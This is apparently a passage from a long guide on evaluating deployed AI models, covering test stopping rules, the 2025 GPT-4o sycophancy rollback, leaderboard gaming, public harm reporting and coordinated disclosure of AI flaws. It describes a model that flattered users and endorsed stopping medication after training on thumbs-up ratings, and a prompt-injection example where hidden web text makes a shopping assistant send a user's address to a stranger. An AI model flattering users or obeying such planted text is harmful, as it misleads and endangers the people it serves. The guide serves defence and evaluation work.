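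Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. They did better for the kinds of misconduct whose rates changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Outsiders can use a version of the method that relies on public data. Forecasts made by replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made with OpenAI's private data.

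### When to stop testing and what to say afterwards

An evaluator who stops whenever the results look good can make almost any model pass, so the evaluator should set the stopping rule before testing starts. For random tests, the evaluator can choose the highest acceptable failure rate and divide three by it to get the number of tests. If one failure in 10,000 is acceptable, the evaluator runs 30,000 tests, and the model passes only if it fails none of them.

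The developer also has to count every round of testing. A model that fails once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without failing. If the developer tests ten versions that are all equally bad, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Publishing only that version's result would be misleading.

Kaur suggests choosing the number of tests according to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and that the evaluator starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If a dangerous model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable model fails 0.5% of the time, the evaluator needs 915 tests without a failure before release. If a dangerous model fails only once in 10,000 tests, and an acceptable one still fails half as often, the number rises to about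 92,000. For still rarer failures, the number becomes impractical, and the developer has to rely on other evidence.

Williams and colleagues published a stopping rule before they looked at how GPT-5.4 behaved after release. They would search about 700,000 responses for new kinds of misconduct. If no new kind appeared at least ten times, they would conclude that none occurred in 0.00286% or more of responses. A new kind that occurred at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, so the total risk of error was at most about 5%.

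The rule of three would have given a limit about seven times lower, but it assumes that the auditors could recognise a new kind of misconduct from a single example. Requiring ten examples was more realistic, though it still assumed that the auditors would notice any kind that appeared that often. They found no new kind, but this result is consistent with nearly 300 cases of an unknown kind in every 10 million responses.

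A red team has no fixed number of tests to complete, so its organiser needs a different rule for when to stop. A falling number of new flaws may only mean that the testers have run out of ideas. A better check is to bring in a team with different methods and count how many of its findings are new. In the earlier example, 18 of the 30 flaws the second team found were new, so the search was far from finished. The organiser could decide in advance to keep adding teams until one finds no new serious flaws or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the organiser should say so in the report.

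Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate that came with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Without those figures, readers can't calculate even the simplest limit. With them, they can judge whether the developer's claim goes too far:

| Result | What the evaluator can say | What the result does not support |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 independent tests that resemble ordinary use | "With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations fail" | "The model does not fail" |
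| No jailbreak after 200 hours of expert work | "This team found no jailbreak with this access and in this time" | "Attackers will not find one" |
| Two teams found 58 flaws, and the overlap suggests about 42 more | "Dozens of flaws probably remain, perhaps more if the teams think alike" | "The model has 42 flaws left" |
| A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies, from a method that is usually within a factor of five | "We expect between 2 and 50 if people use the model as they used the last one" | "There will be 10 failures per 100,000 replies" |

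## How to collect and use reports and opinions from the public

Once a model is released, its users see far more of its behaviour than any tester could. Developers can learn from ratings, reports of harm, and opinions on how models should behave. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to stop taking their medication, and it praises the idea. The user may give the answer a thumbs-up because it pleased them, while their sister may report it as dangerous. A survey may find that most people want chatbots to suggest seeing a doctor first. A developer who substitutes one kind of feedback for another can make a model worse while its ratings improve.

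### How ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and popularity with users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

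The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the flattery worse.

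Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's own expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but its pre-launch checks did not test for it. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to a few testers' vague unease, and it launched the new version.

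The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on these measures.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained online that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company published its first statement the following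 night, 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In that statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Dai and colleagues consider the users' complaints essential to the rollback. OpenAI lists user feedback as only one of the signals it was watching, so the public posts may have mattered less than they appeared to from outside. But the posts, unlike the ratings, included the text of the bad answers, so anyone could see what was wrong with them.

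The problem was also unusually easy to publicise because it affected many kinds of users and people shared the examples, which were often funny or shocking. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but did not lead to a similarly quick fix. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because this second problem was more complex and a rollback could not solve it. They also suspect that a series of personal stories put less pressure on OpenAI than thousands of people visibly agreeing about the same fault.

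After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Other developers can adopt the rule about testers' judgement with little effort. When testers' judgement conflicts with the ratings, someone can read a sample of the highest-rated answers before the launch to learn why people liked them.

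### Can developers game a preference leaderboard?

Public votes also determine how models rank on Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who have not all met each other. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, leaving ties aside. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51%.

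*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. The researchers found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

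Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. If the margin of error is 20 points either way, the standard error is about 10 points, and the luckiest of ten identical copies will on average score about 15 points too high. The researchers tested this on the real site by submitting two copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

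In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators rejected much of this. They argued that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the site had not really claimed that one was better. They estimated that even 50 private tests would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. They also said that any developer could test privately, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models that year.

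The operators have the better argument about luck. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures depend mainly on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. Luck alone produces gains of 10 or 20 points, which fresh votes remove.

Fresh votes do not help if a developer picks the version that is best at winning votes. The operators defended this in a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, writing that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". But the GPT-4o update suited people's preferences too, at least in the A/B test. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the downloadable one. The operators, quoted by Willison (2025), described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and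 said that Meta should have made this clearer.

Developers can also learn from the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received 30%. In their experiment, a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9% on a related benchmark, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without Arena data, but it did little better on other tasks. LMArena replied that the benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure the effect on human votes. The results still suggest that training on Arena data can make a model better at similar questions without improving it much at other tasks.

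The operators have since made several changes, listed in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). In July 2025 they strengthened two filters. One limits how often the same prompt can count and removes about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name. In September they started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. They also began marking scores from anonymous pre-release tests as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

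The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked for such a list after finding that 205 models had effectively disappeared from the contests, although the official list included 47. A developer that wants a score published just before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones that do badly. Arena has not adopted the researchers' proposals to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

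A high position on Arena is reasonable evidence that visitors like a model's answers, but poor evidence that the answers are accurate on subjects voters cannot judge. Most voters would have been happy, for example, with the tidy table of liver values that Google's AI Overviews produced.

### Where people can report harm

A report button next to the answer is the easiest channel for an ordinary user to find. It can also attach the conversation and the exact version of the model, which users rarely know. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the user's location and the service through which they used the model, because one model may run on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems the researchers surveyed asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

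OpenAI's form for reporting content has between six and nine required fields. The survey found no option to report anonymously through it, and no arrangement for passing reports to other organisations or publishing them. That protects users' private conversations, but outsiders cannot count the complaints or check what OpenAI did about them. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports at all. Someone whose chatbot conversation was about an illness or a crime may decide not to report a problem if they have to give their name. (Security researchers with a technical flaw to report usually need a different channel.)

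The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone about any AI system, allows anonymity and makes its entries public. The OECD's monitor collects news stories about AI from around the world. Both are good places to learn what has already gone wrong with a kind of product. For example, a hospital that plans to buy an AI system can search them for failures of similar systems and include those failures in its own tests.

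Neither database can show how often a particular model fails. Dai and colleagues point out that the entries are mostly news events, and that many concern how people used a system. One entry is about New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The number of entries also depends on what journalists cover, so a famous chatbot will collect more than an obscure one with the same faults.

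### Combining many reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose a different arrangement called aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by one system report their own experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns, some of which lead to action. In their example for ChatGPT, users would send a transcript with a comment, and a pattern of dangerous flattery would lead OpenAI to restore the previous version and investigate why its tests had missed the problem. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

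One model for collecting public reports is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the US government uses to collect reports of illness after vaccination. One report proves little, because people also fall ill by coincidence, so the system's staff look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. In 2021 doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later analysed the reports together and found that the increased risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single case could have shown.

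The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints too, but mainly passes each one to the bank concerned, which has to reply, so individual customers may get an answer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from such patterns. An AI developer that replies to every report but never counts them to find patterns would have the same weakness.

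Who collects the reports affects what they can find out and what they can do about it. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore or hide the results. An organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital with software that writes up doctors' appointments, can warn its staff and complain to the supplier. An independent group can publish what it finds, but it sees only the reports and has to raise money to continue. The Mozilla Foundation ran one such project in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers used a browser extension to record YouTube videos that they regretted watching. The project found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

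### What a sixfold increase in reports means

Suppose a developer has received 1,000 reports about a new version of its model, and 30 of them (3%) mention flattery. Of the 10,000 reports about all its other versions, 50 (0.5%) mention flattery. The share is six times as large for the new version. Drug safety specialists call this ratio a proportional reporting ratio.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The usual formula gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 3.8 to 9.4, if the reports are independent. But a developer that checks 100 topics at the 5% significance level should expect about five false alarms, and more if it repeats the check every week. Dai and colleagues describe a statistical test for repeated checks that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit.

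The 3% is a share of reports, not conversations, so it is not a failure rate. Suppose the new version has had 10 million conversations. If one flattered user in 1,000 sends a report, the 30 reports represent 30,000 flattering conversations, or 0.3% of the total. If only one in 100,000 does, they represent 3 million, or 30%. It is impossible to tell from the reports alone which estimate is closer. Flattery is probably among the least reported flaws, because the people it affects most tend to enjoy it.

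Nor does the ratio prove that flattery has become six times as common. If the new version fixed so many other bugs that total complaints per conversation fell to a sixth, flattery would take up six times as large a share without being any more frequent. The ratio can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's answers:

| What happens | Flattery reports on the new version | Share | Ratio to the other versions |
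|---|---|---|---|
| The original count | 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 6 |
| An outage brings in 5,000 complaints about the service | 30 of 6,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| News stories about flattery double the number of people who report it | 60 of 1,030 | 5.8% | About 12 |
| Staff remove 25 flattery reports that came from one organised campaign | 5 of 975 | 0.5% | About 1 |

The outage is the most dangerous case because it hides a real problem just when staff are busiest. Developers can avoid this by excluding complaints about outages and billing from the count. They can also compare flattery reports per million conversations, a rate that does not change when other complaints rise or fall. Outside groups usually cannot calculate this rate because they do not know how many conversations there were.

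Different groups also report at different rates. If a new version becomes popular in a country where few people know about the report button, a serious problem there may produce almost no reports. Breaking the figures down by language and country can reveal this, but developers then have to collect more information about the people who report.

Organised campaigns are harder to deal with. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd posts hostile reviews of a product, often over a dispute that has little to do with its quality. Staff can look for reports that arrive within a few hours, repeat the same sentences or come from new accounts. But people can also organise a campaign in good faith. A patients' charity might ask its members to report bad medical advice, and deleting their reports because they arrived together would remove the best evidence available. Staff should count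 reports from a suspected campaign separately and read the transcripts.

The ratio of 6 is a good reason to investigate. The developer can read the 30 transcripts to see whether the model flattered people, then give the same several hundred prompts to the new version and the previous one. Graders who don't know which version wrote each answer can count the flattering ones. This gives a rate of flattery for each version on those prompts. If the new version is clearly worse, the developer has grounds to roll it back and can add the prompts to the tests for its next launch. If the harm could be severe, as with advice to stop taking medication, the developer should restore the old version before doing the count.

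### Asking the public how models should behave

Reports can reveal that a model breaks its developer's rules, but people may also disagree with the rules themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. In its first statement on the flattery episode, OpenAI said it was looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those the Model Spec implied and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, it drafted possible changes to the document, adopted some and put off or rejected others.

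Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of a written constitution, a set of principles about how they should act. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and to propose their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, then turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution. This overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

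The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covered nine social categories. The consultation is one of the few whose effect on a model anyone has measured. It affected Anthropic's products much less: for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the far longer constitution it published in January 2026. Experts can find contradictions in a long document that a survey would miss, but their comments don't show what most users want.

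On 14 September 2026, Microsoft invited anyone to comment on a draft code for its own AI models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft concentrates on keeping humans in control (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide the development of its models from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the company had not yet used the draft in training. Comments could therefore still affect the models as well as the code's wording, though nobody outside Microsoft can yet tell by how much.

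People who read a 37-page draft and write a response are likely to be unusual, and many will be campaigners, researchers or employees of rival companies. They may have the best arguments, but the number of responses on each side means little, and an organised group can easily increase it. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the participants in their surveys, which makes it much harder for such a group to skew the results. But 1,000 people are too few to represent the many cultures in which people use ChatGPT, and Anthropic's participants all came from one country. A developer could use an open consultation to collect objections it had not thought of, and then a survey to find out how many people share them.

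A survey that asks people about a general rule should also show them pairs of answers and ask which one follows it. Most people will probably agree that a chatbot should not flatter its users, but some of them will still give a thumbs-up when it flatters them. People asked only about the rule may not realise what it implies for their own conversations.

In all these cases, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. It has good reasons to keep the final decision, since a majority could vote for something illegal, dangerous or unfair to a minority. But a company that can ignore any answer may use a consultation mainly as publicity. Microsoft can guard against this by publishing the comments it receives, the changes it made, and its reasons for rejecting the main objections. Dai and colleagues add that consent is a continuing process, and want the public to be able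 to raise problems for as long as a system is in use. A person who supported a rule in a survey might change their mind after using a model that follows it for a year.

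## How to report a flaw and get it fixed

Developers can tell that something is wrong from a pattern of complaints, but their engineers usually need a well-documented case to fix it. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it later on an agreed timetable. Computer security specialists have worked this way for about three decades, and AI developers have adopted the practice, though it suits their products less well.

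Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make an AI shopping assistant send its user's home address to a stranger. She has to show that this happens and find out which companies' assistants it affects. The developers then have to decide how urgent the flaw is, fix it and check that the fix works.

### Reproducing the flaw and writing the report

The researcher first repeats the attack on her own account with an invented address, so that she harms nobody. If it works in 12 of 200 attempts, she should report that 6% success rate, because an engineer who tries the attack only ten times has a 54% chance of seeing it fail every time and might dismiss the report as a mistake.

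Longpre and Appel presented a standard flaw report in 2025, from a paper with 34 authors. Some of its fields are optional, and software fills in others automatically. For the shopping assistant, it might look like this:

| Field | What the researcher might write |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant's name and model version, used through its website |
| Timestamps | When she found the flaw and when she last reproduced it |
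| Description | Hidden text on a web page makes the assistant send the user's address to a stranger |
| Steps to reproduce | A copy of the page, the user's request and the full conversation |
| Policy violated | The developer's rule against sharing personal data without consent |
| Tags for setting priorities | Privacy, AI agents, may affect other developers |
| Frequency, for flaws in a model's output | 12 of 200 attempts with the same page and request |

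Some evidence is illegal to keep or send. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher who attaches them to a report may be committing a crime. She should ask the authorities that handle such material how to report it.

### What FLARE-AI built and tested

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, so that a researcher could fill in one form instead of several. The 12 existing systems they surveyed had between 7 fields (on one of OpenAI's forms) and 53 (on a form run by the research organisation MITRE). Recipients said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public in order to decide what to handle first, but only two of the forms had a field for this. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

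FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the right authorities and stops there. Otherwise, the answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear next, only six of which are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, public agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI does not store a copy.

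The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Academics pointed out that sycophancy may look minor in one conversation but be severe across a society, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and society.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Some of the terms confused them, and the form had no "unknown" option for when they could not identify a model. The team fixed both problems. The sessions tested whether people could use the form, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

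### Why AI flaws fit software disclosure badly

A conventional software flaw is usually in particular lines of code in a numbered version, and an engineer who repeats the same steps will usually see the same failure. An AI model may fail on one attempt and not on the next. Its developer may also change it without giving users a new version number. If an attack stops working, the researcher who found it may not know whether the developer has fixed the flaw or the model just happened not to fail on her latest attempts.

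Even in ordinary software, it is hard to agree on how severe a flaw is. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude models to find flaws in other organisations' programs. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the people who maintain the programs. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. With an AI model, the researcher who reports a flaw and the developer may not even agree that it is one. For example, a researcher might report an answer as flattery when the developer considers it friendly.

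Many companies have not decided what they want people to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 46 acknowledged AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure programmes and took steps to encourage reports. The most common approach was to leave old software policies unchanged.

Software products can share a flaw when they share code, but AI models can share one even when different companies built them separately, because similar training can leave similar weaknesses. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore treats universal jailbreaks as a problem for several companies to coordinate on, rather than a bug in one company's product. It also notes that people can retrain open models, which puts some affected copies beyond the original developer's control.

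### Reaching every affected developer

If the researcher reports the hidden-text attack to one company, its competitors may never hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with each other. The researcher could test every assistant on the market, but that would take weeks, and she often could not tell which shops used the same model.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to take over this work. It would receive the report and pass it to the affected developers, the companies that build products on their models, the websites that host the models, and government agencies. The public would see it after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report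 tagged "Llama 3.3".

The main advantage of a centre is that the researcher would no longer have to find and negotiate with every recipient. A centre could also notice when reports about different products describe the same weakness. FLARE-AI can already send a report to several companies, but somebody still has to follow up with those that do not reply.

A centre would also hold working attacks that nobody had fixed yet, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. Every extra recipient of an attack increases the risk of a leak, so the centre could send developers a description first and release the working attack only to those that confirm they are affected. It would need rules about who runs it, since a centre controlled by the largest developers might be slow to publish flaws in their models.

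The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates the disclosure of software flaws and has begun to handle AI ones. It already has much of the necessary expertise, so expanding it would probably be quicker than founding a new organisation. But most reports do not need to go through a centre. Users can report a wrong refusal by one company's chatbot directly to that company, and a centre that had to process every such complaint would have less time for the dangerous flaws that several companies share.

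### Legal risks and safe harbour

A researcher who attacks an AI product can lose her account or face a lawsuit even if she only wants to help. Companies' terms of service may forbid jailbreaks, reverse engineering or automated data collection. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act restricts unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, for example, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT for the case had amounted to hacking (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025).

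In March 2024, an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith researchers. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue these researchers (the legal part) or suspend their accounts (the technical part). Both parts would cover research on any flaw, including harmful answers, whereas most existing promises covered only security.

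Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven developers and found that none fully protected researchers. Meta, for example, kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and support them if a third party makes a claim against them. According to HackerOne's guidance, a company cannot decide alone whether research was in good faith, and cannot withdraw its protection afterwards.

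However, companies have to opt in, and the promise covers only systems they own or control. If the shop adopts the framework but its assistant runs on another company's model, the company that built the model has promised nothing. HackerOne's announcement does not mention account suspensions. A researcher should check the terms of every company involved and ask for written permission where the terms are unclear.

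In 2022, the US Justice Department also announced that it would stop seeking charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, warned in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also does not prevent companies from suing researchers.

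Company policies were still narrow in early 2026. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vetted and selected the members of its own red-teaming network. Anthropic's policy allowed researchers to do only what was "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability existed. That limit is sensible for an unlocked database, where one look is enough, but harder to apply to a model, where measuring a 6% failure rate may take hundreds of attempts. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

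Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers to escape punishment. Supporters of safe harbours reply that only people who obey the law and the company's disclosure rules would qualify, and that they would have to justify their actions afterwards. A criminal who used stolen addresses or demanded money for silence would not qualify. The current rules also discourage honest researchers more than criminals, who ignore them.

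This answers the worry about lawsuits well, but works less well for account suspensions. If someone with a protected account extracts instructions for a biological weapon, a review afterwards comes too late. Klyman and colleagues accept that companies may have to vet researchers in advance, or review suspensions that seem unfair, with help from independent reviewers. A developer could reasonably promise not to sue any good-faith researcher, but exempt from suspension only those whom it or an independent body has checked. For less dangerous subjects, a quick way to appeal a suspension might be enough.

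### Agreeing on a date

A researcher should propose a publication date in her first report, because a developer with no deadline can put off the repair. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its systems, but it expects them to notify it first and asks them to coordinate the timing.

Anthropic's disclosure deadlines for other organisations are a useful starting point. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 90 days for flaws Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. It may allow another 14 days if the recipient is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to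 involve an outside coordinator.

After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. This wait is less useful for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where an update can reach everyone at once. With an open model, 30 days may be far too short, because some people will never replace the copy they downloaded. In that case, the researcher could publish a description of the weakness and withhold the working attack.

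A date for making a flaw public is harder to agree on when several companies' models share it. If one company fixes the flaw in a week and announces this, attackers may work out how to use it against the others. But if everyone waits for the slowest company, users of all the products go longer without knowing about the flaw. The companies could agree on a final date at the start and allow one short extension for any company that can show it is working on a fix.

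### Triage and the queue for repairs

Triage means deciding which reports are real, which are new and which are most urgent. The shopping assistant's developer would first try to reproduce the attack, using the version and settings in the report. It would then consider how badly the flaw could hurt someone, how easily an attacker could use it and how many people it exposes. A leaked home address can put a person in danger, and anyone can put hidden text on a web page, so the developer should rank this report near the top even though the attack usually fails.

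Duplicate reports can take up a lot of staff time. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that similar reports with slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Developers also need people who can act on the results. Professional Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have drawn up principles for programmes that accept reports of safeguard failures. The principles are based partly on established methods for handling software flaws.

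Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software shows how large a queue can become. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 that it sent without the firms' review. Maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. In May, according to Openwall (2026), they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or about one in sixteen. The patched share had doubled by November, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

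VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 candidates, and Poireault (2026) repeated the number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Dividing either figure by all the candidates makes maintainers look slower than they are, because they had not received most of the candidates.

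VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, makes a stronger case about the quality of the reports. The firms' 94.2% confirmation rate covers only a sixth of the candidates, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since 26 October, because so many were arriving from all sources.

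Delays begin before maintainers receive a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company is limited by how many findings people can check. The service offers free scans to projects that sign up, and maintainers can ask for unreviewed findings, which reach them sooner but which they have to check themselves. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The comparison is rough because the two programmes search different projects, but an organisation that sends out AI-generated reports should expect to spend more on checking flaws than on finding them.

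The ledger covers ordinary software, much of it maintained by volunteers. The developer of a commercial AI model has paid staff and controls the servers, so it can often act faster. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day and the shared-link flaw in about a week, though these flaws were in conventional software around the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. For AI models, the longest delay may therefore still be in getting the report to the right person. That could change if automated attackers begin sending developers thousands of unsolicited reports, as Claude has sent to software maintainers.

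### Fixing the flaw and testing the fix

The shopping assistant's developer could block the exact hidden text that the researcher reported. This takes minutes, but an attacker can get round it by changing a few words. The developer could also retrain the model on examples of the attack, or add a rule in ordinary software that prevents the assistant from sending an address until the user approves. The rule would still work if an attacker reworded the hidden text, but it would not stop hidden text from making the assistant do something else, such as buying the wrong product. The developer might add the rule at once and retrain the model later.

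Retraining can fix the reported example without fixing the flaw. It makes the desired answer more likely on the training examples, but if those all resemble the researcher's page, the model may learn to recognise that kind of page instead of learning to ignore instructions from strangers. A retest that uses only the original page cannot detect this.

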